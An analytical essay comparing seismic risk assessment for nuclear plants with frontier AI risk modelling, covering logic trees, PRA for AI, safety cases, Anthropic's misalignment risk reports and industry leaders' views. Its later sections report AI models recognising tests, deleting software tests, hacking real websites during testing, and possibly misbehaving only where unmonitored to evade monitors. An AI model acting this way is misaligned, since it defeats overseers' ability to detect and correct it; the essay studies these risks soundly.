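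Some disagreements disappear at this stage because they were only misunderstandings. In the NRC's later study of the Peach Bottom reactor, experts gave probabilities for the pressure at which the containment building would fail, but they turned out to understand the question differently. Some of the debate was about whether the building had one true failure pressure, which nobody knew, or whether the pressure would vary from one accident to another.

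The committee did not expect the remaining disagreements to end in scientific consensus. Each evaluator gives her own view and estimates what the whole community of informed specialists would think if they had seen the same data and heard the same arguments. The aim is to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of that community's views.

This is easier to agree on than the science. At the committee's trial workshops, experts differed over which ground-motion model they would use if they could have only one, but the weights they assigned to the whole set of models were very similar. The committee was testing its own method on people who had agreed to take part, so the result may make the method look better than it is. Still, it shows that experts can disagree about the answer and describe the disagreement in the same way.

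The committee preferred to give panel members equal weight, with an exception for outliers. Suppose one of five experts accepts only his own model. Equal weights give his view 20%. If there are four more specialists outside the panel, and they all think like the other members, only one specialist in nine, or 11%, holds his view. The integrator may reduce the view's weight accordingly, after testing whether this changes the result. Independent reviewers follow the work to guard against abuse of that power. A National Academies review panel judged in *Summary and Conclusions* that the report made "substantial contributions" to the field.

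### A logic tree with two branches

Analysts include the range of expert views in the calculation with a logic tree, a diagram that branches wherever experts disagree about what is true. Each branch has a weight, the probability that its answer is right. An event tree instead branches according to what might happen in an accident.

Consider a reactor near a fault that may or may not be active, again with invented numbers. If the fault is active, shaking strong enough to damage the plant will occur 500 times in a million years. If it is dead, other sources will still produce such shaking 10 times in a million years. The evaluators give a weight of 0.2 to the fault being active and 0.8 to its being dead. The mean hazard is

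0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 10 = 108 per million years

or about once in 9,300 years. The active branch supplies 100 of the 108, although the evaluators think it is probably wrong.

| Weight on the fault being active | Mean hazard per million years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 59 |
| 0.2 | 108 |
| 0.5 | 255 |
| 1 | 500 |

If one geologist is certain that the fault is active and another is certain that it is not, their hazard estimates differ by a factor of 50. If one gives a 10% chance that it is active and the other a 50% chance, their estimates differ by a factor of about four. The tree has turned a disagreement over whether the hazard exists into a disagreement over a parameter, which a safety margin can cover. A designer can repeat the calculation for increasingly strong shaking until the mean hazard is low enough, then build for that level.

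A full study has many splits, and the analyst multiplies the weights along each path. If the evaluators also give one formula for how shaking fades a weight of 0.7, the path that combines that formula with an active fault has a weight of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.

The weights describe ignorance, which research can reduce, while the frequencies describe chance. With thousands of years of records, geologists would know whether the fault was active and one weight would become 1, but they still could not predict whether strong shaking would occur next year. Budnitz and colleagues therefore warned against giving decision-makers only the mean. The mean in this example is 108, which nobody on the panel believes is the true figure, because it must be either 500 or 10.

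A logic tree is less useful when experts disagree over evidence. A geologist who dismisses the prehistoric traces entirely will give zero weight to everything that depends on them. The committee's answer was to make her defend that weight to the people who collected the traces, and then to ask what weight the wider community would give, but this may not change her mind.

### What the method needed

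A 1998 trial at two reactor sites, Watts Bar in Tennessee and Vogtle in Georgia, supported the committee's diagnosis. Discussion of the data considerably reduced the artificial disagreements. A later Livermore study, *Comparison of the PSHA results of the 1993-EUS- update and the 1998-TIP* (2001), found that the trial's mean hazard for Watts Bar still differed from the laboratory's 1993 figure by a factor of six at high levels of shaking. This time analysts could trace the gap to different ground-motion models and to a zone of earthquakes in eastern Tennessee that the trial had added. With the same ground-motion model in both studies, the difference fell to about a factor of two.

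They could do this because both studies had the same structure. Since the late 1960s, nearly everyone in the field had described hazard in terms of earthquake sources, how often earthquakes occur and how shaking weakens with distance, so analysts could swap one input and see how the result changed. The specialists also had earthquake catalogues. Even a catalogue with few large earthquakes contains many small ones, and an expert who gives an implausible rate has to explain why it does not fit that record.

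They also had a regulator, the NRC, that needed a number. It paid for one study, prompted the other and helped pay for the committee that tried to prevent a repeat. Without that pressure, two groups could have gone on publishing different answers indefinitely. The work was also expensive, with the committee expecting a major study to cost a million dollars or more.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says analysts have applied the committee's process consistently since then. The procedure was more settled than the figures, which continued to change. For 29 reactor sites in the central and eastern states, the agency had used a median probability of one in 100,000 per year that shaking would exceed the level in the plant's design. The NRC's *Issue 199* reports that preliminary work by the Geological Survey in 2004 raised this to about one in 15,000, mainly because of new ground-motion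 models. The committee had hoped only that results would last five to ten years, or until important new information arrived.

### Agreement before Fukushima

The most serious objection is that experts can agree and be wrong. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed its Fukushima Daiichi plant, licensed in the 1960s, for a tsunami 3.1 metres high. That figure came from waves that reached a nearby port after an earthquake in Chile in 1960. In 2002 TEPCO raised the design height to 5.7 metres, using a new method from Japan's society of civil engineers that relied largely on historical earthquakes.

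That history included no great earthquake in the part of the ocean trench directly off Fukushima. But if such an earthquake happens once in 1,000 years on average, a 400-year record has about a two in three chance of containing none. For the 300-year eastern American record, the chance is about three in four.

Some disputed that a gap in the record meant safety. In the same year, a Japanese government panel concluded that a tsunami-producing earthquake of about magnitude 8 could strike anywhere along the trench. Geologists had also found sand that a tsunami in 869 had carried far inland to the north of the plant. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers applied the panel's assumption and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres. The company's managers doubted the assumption, asked the civil engineers to study it, and did not build higher defences in the meantime.

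On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami about 14 metres high over ground 10 metres above the sea. Applying a safety factor of 2 to the 5.7-metre figure would have given 11.4 metres, still too low. The important dispute was about whether great earthquakes occurred off Fukushima at all, and whether old sand deposits and a geological argument could outweigh the written record.

A logic tree might have helped here. Suppose TEPCO had given the panel's view a weight of only 0.2, and that view implied a wave would flood the site once in 1,000 years. That branch alone would have produced a flood once in 5,000 years, twice as often as the NRC's working limit for core damage from all causes. The danger would not have shown in the median, because most of the weight was on the other branch. Livermore's first means were so erratic because they were sensitive to extreme views. That sensitivity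 would have been useful in Japan, though an integrator too ready to play down outliers would have removed it.

However, even a perfect survey of expert opinion would have understated the earthquake, because few specialists expected one of magnitude 9.0 there. An earthquake of that size releases about 16 times as much energy as one of magnitude 8.2, the size the panel had in mind. The committee's method can represent what experts know and how unsure they are, but it cannot add a branch that nobody has proposed. Budnitz and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that each large earthquake brings major new insights.

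In 2012 the NRC asked the owners of 96 of the country's 104 commercial reactors to recalculate their earthquake hazard, as Power Magazine reported in *Heed New Seismic Model, NRC Tells Nuclear Plants in Central, Eastern U.S.* The owners were to use a new model of earthquake sources, which the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI had developed together over four years at a cost of $7 million. It replaced the separate models that the regulator and the industry had used since the 1980s.

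## What AI developers have in place of a failure model

Earthquake specialists had a shared method, a record of past events and a regulator that needed a numerical estimate. Frontier AI developers have some of this for cyberattacks but very little for misalignment.

In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported finding no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling at a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them. Some of the paper's authors have designed methods of their own, so they had little reason to understate the field's progress.

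### The four parts of a failure model, applied to AI

A failure model starts with a list of failure modes, which engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can usually specify and bound. Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system, which people use for many kinds of tasks in settings its developers never planned for. For cyberattacks, analysts at least share a catalogue, MITRE ATT&CK, which breaks real attacks into standard steps. They have no equivalent for loss of control, meaning scenarios in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

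Workshop participants thought that many current estimates are lower bounds, because any one study covers only some scenarios. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe enough.

Engineers also need a rule that links each failure mode to something they can measure. A bridge engineer calculates from the drawings how much load a girder can carry. AI developers cannot predict a model's behaviour from its design. As Touzet and colleagues explain, training fits billions of variables to data and gives nobody a blueprint of the system's logic. Developers rely instead on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A good score is evidence that a model can do something, such as find a flaw in a program, but the harm also depends on who uses that skill, against whom, and what defences they meet.

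Modellers have not agreed on how to connect the quantities in an AI risk model. Some use the fault trees and event trees of reactor engineers, and others use Bayesian networks, diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others. Most assume that the quantities vary independently, partly because modelling the relationships between them is laborious. A model with five quantities has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45. Jackson and colleagues consider the assumption rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Reactor analysts make the same mistake when they treat two generators in one basement as independent.

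The data for risk models come from tests, incident records and expert judgment, and all three have weaknesses. An AI system may detect that it is being tested. Incident records seldom show what the AI contributed. Few experts understand both AI and the field where the harm would occur. Above all, modellers have no catastrophes to check their predictions against, and they are trying to prevent any from happening. They can still check individual parts of a risk model, for example by running a trial to measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers and comparing the result with the figure in the model.

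The last requirement is a target for acceptable risk. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, gives two examples. NASA accepts up to a 1 in 270 chance that a mission kills its crew. Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb, decided he would leave the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. His colleagues could then calculate whether the bomb met his limit, because they understood the physics.

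AI companies have mostly described their limits in words, such as "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) proposes conditions for accepting residual risk, the risk that remains after all protective measures. The risk must be limited and justified, and its assessment must stay open to revision. The paper rejects the idea that a risk becomes acceptable once a developer has applied every available safeguard. This is a useful correction because those safeguards may be poor. But the conditions include no numerical limit, so two developers could both claim to meet them while one accepts a thousand times more risk than the other.

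### Sorting hazards into bands

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) have tried to build the missing parts of a failure model. Their paper, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, starts from reactor engineers' methods and changes them where they do not fit AI. Engineers can combine the failure rates of a power grid's generators and transformers, but a neural network does not divide into parts with failure rates of their own, and an AI system may also find new ways to fail. The researchers compare the task to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

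An assessor using their method, called PRA for AI, works through three stages:

1. She searches for hazards using a fixed classification of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what it can reach and act on, and the areas of society it could affect. She considers both what it might do too well and what it might do badly.
2. She traces pathways from each hazard to harm. She works forwards from what the system can do, and backwards from a harm to what the system would need to cause it.
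3. She assigns each pathway a band for likelihood and one for severity, records her evidence and assumptions, and combines the results in a report card.

The bands span orders of magnitude because the data will not support anything finer. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, summarise the method's formula for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

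Suppose an assessor is certain the capability exists. She puts the chance of misuse between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and the chance of harm after misuse between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The overall chance of harm is then between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. This range is wide, but it would still settle some disputes, such as one with a colleague who thought the chance was 1 in 10.

The systematic search also makes it harder to overlook a hazard just because nobody talks about it. It cannot supply a failure rate for misalignment, and the formula fits that case poorly because a misaligned system can cause harm without anyone misusing it. The middle term has to become the probability that the system acts against its developers' intentions, which is the quantity experts disagree about most.

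### Building an estimate from scenarios

Murray and colleagues aim for more precise figures by modelling a few scenarios in detail. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. In cybersecurity this gives 560 combinations, which they cut down using past incidents and judgment about what is realistic.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success at every stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
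3. Estimate each quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Match the quantities to benchmarks that test relevant skills.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by computer. The program draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times to show the spread of possible results.

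Take an invented case. Ten criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, and a successful attack costs its victim $5 million. An attack has four stages, with chances of success of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, so it succeeds with probability 0.02. The expected damage is

10 × 20 × 0.02 × $5 million = $20 million a year

Now suppose that an AI model helps with the second stage, writing the malicious software, and raises that stage's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. The model also saves enough time for each group to attempt 30 attacks. Each attack succeeds with probability 0.04, and the expected damage rises to $60 million. A defender can see from the calculation that a safeguard at the second stage would remove more of the increase than one that only slowed the attackers down.

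The first five steps draw on both records and opinion. The estimates without AI come largely from incident reports and past attack rates. To check whether reviewers were really reading the estimates, Murray's team secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one expert in a field with good records.

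Estimates of AI's effect depend almost entirely on judgment. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the method, used nine cybersecurity experts for one scenario. They made estimates, discussed them and revised them, much as the earthquake specialists did. This can take experts up to a month of part-time work per scenario, so the researchers also had language models stand in for experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

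The simulated experts closely followed the reasoning of one of two human groups. When Murray's team gave them two benchmarks that test similar skills, their estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. The estimates were consistent, but they could still be wrong. Jackson and colleagues also worry that the method is circular, because the tool for estimating the risk is a version of the technology that poses it.

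| Method | What comes from data | What comes from judgment |
|---|---|---|
| PRA for AI | Test results, study of the model's internal workings, experience with comparable systems | Which hazards matter, how harm would spread, the bands for likelihood and severity |
| Scenario-based estimation | Past attack rates and losses, benchmark scores | Which scenarios to include, how a given score changes each quantity, values with no record |

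Modellers normally add a "leak" term for routes to harm they have not listed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity. In the reactor example, that would mean assuming no flood could reach the generators. They also say their method probably underestimates risks in which rare events cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling those separately.

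They intend the method to cover loss of control as well, but they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. The third step has no equivalent for loss of control, because a world without AI has no cases of AI systems escaping control to use as a baseline. Experts therefore have to judge the whole risk instead of how much AI adds to a known one.

Two such models may still be useful when they disagree on total damage. Jackson's workshop pointed out that they could give very different estimates of annual damage yet rank the same safeguards in the same order, just as the Livermore and EPRI earthquake studies ranked reactor sites in the same order despite their different estimates.

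### Thresholds and safety cases

Most companies make decisions with simpler tools, such as capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of skill at which a developer promises stronger safeguards, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers can test whether a model has this ability before they know how often anyone would try to make such a weapon. Murray and colleagues object that companies have set thresholds for capability but not for risk. A company can therefore report that its model is below a threshold without saying how much risk remains or how much its safeguards removed.

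Some developers also prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Google DeepMind specifies the inputs to its safety cases in more detail than other companies. These inputs include the likelihood of misuse or misalignment and how far safeguards have reduced the risk. But the company gave no quantified confidence level or safety margin for deciding that a risk is acceptable.

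A safety case lets critics challenge individual claims, but it can also look stronger than it is. If an argument depends on ten independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 90%. To reach 99% overall, each claim would need to be about 99.9% certain, and few claims about a new AI system are.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says that safety cases for frontier AI need to be grounded more firmly in established safety engineering, including by considering a system throughout its life. Much of the earlier literature concentrated on whether to deploy a model, although a company may use a model heavily internally long before it makes that decision, or without ever making it.

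### Risk reports without probabilities

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a series of reports on misalignment. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first as a pilot. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), Samuel Bowman describes how six months of work and information from hundreds of people went into a 60-page report on nine routes to catastrophic harm. He found that real deployments had constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

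The company's ratings have since risen.

| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those deployed by summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models | Very low |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2 | Low |

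None of these ratings is a probability. In December 2025, the engineer writing for MIRI knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the residual risk from its work. Anthropic's 2026 reports still describe that risk in words. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its document on Mythos 5, which had called the alignment risk "low" where the main text said "very low". Readers could not tell whether the corrected estimate was half the original or a hundredth of it.

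The August report does have a structure. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through it claim by claim. Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that would appear in many situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular ones. For each it uses the same formula:

risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

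This resembles a reactor calculation with words in place of numbers, which makes the probabilities hard to multiply. If "unlikely" means 1 in 10, two independent unlikely conditions have a combined probability of 1 in 100. If it means 1 in 1,000, the combined probability is 1 in a million.

Many of the report's claims also depend on a single claim, that the models are poor at concealing misbehaviour. If that is true, Anthropic can treat the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that there is none. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims fail if it is false. An engineer would call this a common cause of failure, like the tank of compressed air that several valves shared at Browns Ferry.

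The report's main list has eight routes to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research and a model copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic judges this list sufficient, but Mowshowitz disagrees. A developer that has thought carefully about eight dangers has probably handled those better than the ones it missed, so success against the eight is weak evidence about the rest. Rasmussen's team had a similar problem with its list of reactor accidents, although later analysts could add fire and recalculate.

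Anthropic wrote in a later document on Mythos 5.1 that raising the rating to "low" reflected "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz agrees with the increase and credits the company for disclosing so much that it could have kept quiet.

Outside reviewers can test the reasoning to some extent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, although it thought several supporting claims were weak. It was confident partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR also found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for the risks of automated research.

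METR could say that an argument was weak but, unlike the critics and defenders of WASH-1400, could not say by what factor the risk estimate might be wrong. Public use also can't provide reassurance about Model 2. Anthropic's staff use the model heavily for programming and producing data, but the company does not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, welcomes the reports for their transparency but notes that they still depend largely on what the company says about itself.

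### Two borrowed margins

Anthropic tried a more direct equivalent of a safety margin in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The company planned to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. It also wanted the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, with a buffer larger than the gap between tests.

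Suppose, for example, that models become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute and that the company tests again each time effective compute grows fourfold. With a sixfold buffer, the alarm goes off at 100 units. A model with 90 units passes, and the next test, at 360 units, sets off the alarm before the model becomes dangerous. With only a threefold buffer, the alarm goes off at 200 units. A model with 190 units passes, and by the next test it has 760 units and is already dangerous.

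This design was sensible and did not require a theory of why a model might become dangerous. But it assumed that danger grows predictably with effective compute. The company also did not know at what level a model would become dangerous, which is the difficulty with any margin based on limiting capability.

Anthropic has since changed the policy a great deal. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, is built around a roadmap for safety work and regular risk reports. The person who led the rewrite explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements seemed to be distorting the company's safety efforts, and that readers had easily got the impression that Anthropic would pause on its own if necessary. The new approach allows more judgment about each model but gives outsiders less to check than a fixed distance from a tripwire did.

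The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explicitly requires developers who sign it to leave a safety margin when they apply the criteria they set for accepting each major risk. The margin must allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and people getting around the safeguards.

These are reasonable things to allow for, and they correspond roughly to the separate factors that bridge codes apply to uncertain loads and uncertain strengths. The Code does not fix the size of the margin or its unit. An American bridge designer has to multiply truck loads by 1.75, and an inspector can check the multiplication. A developer under the Code chooses the quantity, the limit and the distance between them. One developer could leave a tenfold gap and another a 10% gap, and both could argue that theirs was appropriate.

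### Whether ordinary engineering would be enough

Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI who later became its head of mission alignment, wrote on Twitter in 2021 that AI safety would succeed by adopting the safety practices of other engineering professions. He called the wholesale rejection of these practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he said he wanted hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for each use of AI.

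The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies to him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that would match people at nearly every kind of work.) Byrnes used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flew into the Sun's outer atmosphere. He watched them for years but does not claim to be an expert in their methods.

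In his account, these engineers know exactly what a device must do and in what conditions. They model how it works, from the tolerances of each part to the performance of the whole. They design tests to produce measurements, not just a pass or a fail, and compare them with the model's predictions. A mismatch shows that they missed something. This is how the solar instrument could work the first time in a place where nobody could test it.

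Byrnes thinks developers lack both the specification and the understanding. He imagines an AI system that founds and runs a company the way Jeff Bezos did Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had invented one. The system would be valuable because it did things its owners could not have described in advance.

Byrnes considers a reply Achiam could make, that developers only have to specify what the system must not do. He argues that a capable system that obeys only the letter of the prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list. If the system obeys their spirit, a single instruction not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages. Either way, developers need to understand the system well enough to know that it will comply. One reader suggested using methods from industrial safety that identify unwanted outcomes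 and the conditions in which they can occur. That would shorten the specification, but developers would still need a way to detect those conditions inside a model.

Another objection is that AI will improve gradually, so developers can correct problems as they arise. Byrnes answers that at some point AI systems will have opportunities that no safe test can offer, such as the chance to seize power permanently. He compares gradual testing to checking whether a bomb will ignite the atmosphere by first exploding one a tenth the size, then one a fifth the size. The comparison is fair if the danger comes without warning. Many failures do have warning signs, but engineers can misread them, as they misread the bouncing deck at Tacoma Narrows.

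Readers raised two further points in Achiam's favour. AI companies already write long specifications of how their models should respond to medical questions, requests for weapons and much else, and these seem to work fairly well on current chatbots. Also, Byrnes expects that the dangerous systems won't be language models, and if he is wrong, experience with today's models is more relevant than he thinks.

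Developers can also add redundancy by having one copy of a model check another. If each copy behaves well 99.9% of the time and the copies fail independently, both would fail only once in a million cases. But copies of one model have the same training and probably many of the same faults. If just 5% of failures affect both copies, both fail about once in 20,000 cases, by the same arithmetic as for the two generators. Using models from different companies would help, provided they had not learned the same faults from similar data.

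Byrnes agrees with Achiam on more than their dispute suggests. He regards rigorous engineering as the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time. He doubts that a long document can replace the understanding behind it, and he thinks none of the companies building AGI, including OpenAI, is close to engineering this rigorously.

### Hidden failures

The engineer writing for MIRI draws a distinction from refinery work that helps explain why understanding matters so much. People notice an evident failure in normal operation, as a driver notices a flat tyre on the road, but they discover a hidden failure, such as a flat spare in the boot, only when they need the part that has failed. In a refinery, a fuel valve that nobody uses may be stuck open for years without anyone knowing, until a furnace goes wrong and someone has to close the valve.

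Evident failures are easier to fix because operators see them and can investigate. The engineer fears that AI developers may turn evident failures into hidden ones. Researchers sometimes give a model a fake opportunity to deceive them, and if it does, they have found a failure they can investigate. If they then train the model to pass such tests, it may only learn to recognise them. Similarly, a programming assistant may learn to delete software tests where reviewers seldom look.

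Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on traffic from the company's human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access. Ordinary use would not have revealed the gap, because harmless requests go through whether the filters are on or off.

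Mowshowitz cites another case from Anthropic's testing. On 141,006 occasions a model had internet access that the testers had not intended, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz asks how sure the company can be that it would notice something worse.

Reactor operators test standby equipment on a schedule to find hidden failures. AI developers could test filters and monitors the same way, by regularly sending requests that should trigger them. A hidden aim in a model is harder to test for because there is no agreed signal that should trigger an alarm.

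### What developers can measure

Many AI failures are common and easy to see and count. Developers measure how often a model helps with a harmful request, refuses a harmless one or makes up an answer. Anthropic reported very low rates of needless refusal for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but some deterioration in the handling of conversations about suicide and self-harm. A company that detects a small deterioration can correct it before the next release.

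For failures like these, developers have most of a failure model. They can define the failure, count it, set a target and see whether a change reduces it. They also have far more data than reactor engineers. If 300,000 test requests produce no failures, developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate for requests of that kind is below 1 in 100,000.

Gradual deployment adds to this evidence. A developer can release a model to a few customers, watch what happens, and widen access. METR rightly gave weight to such experience when it reviewed Opus 4.6. If an earlier model had a common and serious fault, the fault would probably have shown by then.

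A low rate of small failures does not necessarily carry over to a more capable system. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos Preview behaved well in typical conversations but posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. *System Card* quotes the company's comparison with an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger by taking them on harder climbs. If a new model makes serious errors a quarter as often, and people trust it with work where each error does ten times the damage, the expected harm is two and a half times as high.

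Developers also have to ask how similar two models are. The August report argues that Mythos 5 and Model 2 should behave much like earlier Claude models because Anthropic trained them in similar ways. Airliner manufacturers reason the same way when they change a proven design a little at a time, but they can list what they have changed in the design. AI developers can list their changes to the training but cannot predict what those changes will do. Some steps between models are also large. Anthropic described the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as bigger than the one from Mythos to Model 2.

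Small failures would be a better guide to large ones if catastrophe required several steps, as most reactor accidents do. Anthropic likewise argues that a model trying to cause serious harm would probably need many attempts, and that the company's monitors would probably catch at least one. If each attempt independently has a one-half chance of being caught, the chance that ten attempts all escape is 1 in 1,024.

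That figure depends on the attempts being independent. A model that can tell which of its actions the company monitors could make all ten attempts where it isn't monitored, and the company would detect none. Anthropic has deliberately trained models to misbehave and found their behaviour easy to detect, though the incidents of 2026 made it less confident that this would hold. These experiments test the monitors, but they are weaker evidence about a model that has learned to avoid them, because the researchers trained their models to misbehave but didn't train them to hide it.

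## What frontier developers disagree about

Developers can count small failures, but they can only judge how likely a much more capable model is to turn against them. In the autumn of 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies gave their judgments publicly. Some wanted the whole industry to slow down, while others said the fears were made up or that something else worried them more.

A leader who rejects a slowdown may not believe that the hazard exists, or she may believe in it and trust her own engineers to deal with it. She may also be as worried as anyone but oppose a slowdown because she expects rivals to ignore it or distrusts whoever would enforce it. Her company keeps building at full speed in every case, so outsiders can easily mistake one belief for another. What would change her mind depends on which belief she holds. If she doubts the hazard, she needs evidence that it is real.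 If she trusts her engineers, she needs evidence that their precautions fail. If she expects rivals to cheat, an agreement she can verify might be enough.

### Positions in late 2026

| Person | Role | Danger stressed | View on slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Loss of control | For, with other companies and countries |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Loss of control, including control that people give away | For a slower pace, against stopping |
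| Demis Hassabis | Head of Google DeepMind | Loss of control | Wants an outside watchdog |
| Elon Musk | Founder of xAI | Loss of control | Wants outside governance |
| Alexandr Wang | Chief AI officer of Meta | Loss of control | Wants the industry to change course |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive of Meta | Concentration of power | Against a coordinated slowdown |
| Yann LeCun | Founder of AMI Labs | The warnings themselves | Wants a different line of research |
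| Jensen Huang | Chief executive of Nvidia, a supplier | None | Dismisses the reasons for it |

Amodei has published the most detailed plan for a slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). He admitted that China's cooperation would be hard to get, but wrote that "we owe it to humanity to try". Altman wrote on X that AI progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He thought safety cases and monitoring were worth their significant costs. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he says that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. He has also called for an agreement between Washington and Beijing. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google.

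Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, sorted fourteen public positions by the main risk each named. Nearly all the American developers named loss of control, including Hassabis, whose company has published a 145-page paper on safety. Martindale (2026) reports in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that xAI's leaders were among those asking for outside governance. Musk fears the technology but is still building it. Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that Musk was promoting SpaceX's own plans for superintelligence on the day Wang published his warning.

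Zuckerberg was an exception on Parekh's list. He fears that a few organisations will control the most powerful AI, so he wants to give billions of people their own superintelligent assistant. Someone with that fear may well think a slowdown run by a handful of companies and governments would make things worse. He and Amodei could each see the other's precaution as a danger.

Wang works for Zuckerberg but sounds more like Amodei. He published his essay on 22 November, after an Anthropic employee announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Wang found it "hard to imagine" that people could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors without human help. He also criticised the industry for treating superintelligence as inevitable. Because he specified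 "unconstrained" self-improvement, he can still agree with Zuckerberg that Meta can build such systems well.

People who fear losing control of AI picture different failures. EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026) contrasts Altman, who said that people should not willingly hand AI the decisions about humanity's direction, with Wang, who feared that people might become unable to keep control of those decisions. Amodei replied that AI could do bounded jobs on its own, such as designing cancer drugs, but that efficiency would not make its political decisions legitimate. A law could stop a government from giving power away, but it would do little against a system that its developers could already no longer control.

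LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also thinks that large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, are a dead end, and he left Meta to build "world models" at AMI instead (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). If he is right about language models, superintelligence is further off than Amodei expects, but that alone would not make it safe. Steven Byrnes shares LeCun's doubts about language models but is far more worried than LeCun about AI.

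Huang called the worries "made up", and Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) reports that he described Amodei's warning as nonsense. His opinion is influential in the industry because his company, Nvidia, supplies chips to many developers, but he does not decide which precautions they take with their models.

Leading Chinese developers have said much less. Parekh looked for Chinese equivalents of the American essays and found none. Martindale reports that the Chinese authorities dismissed the fears as scaremongering, but officials do not speak for every engineer. The engineers may be unworried or may prefer not to contradict their government.

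### Dissent inside the companies

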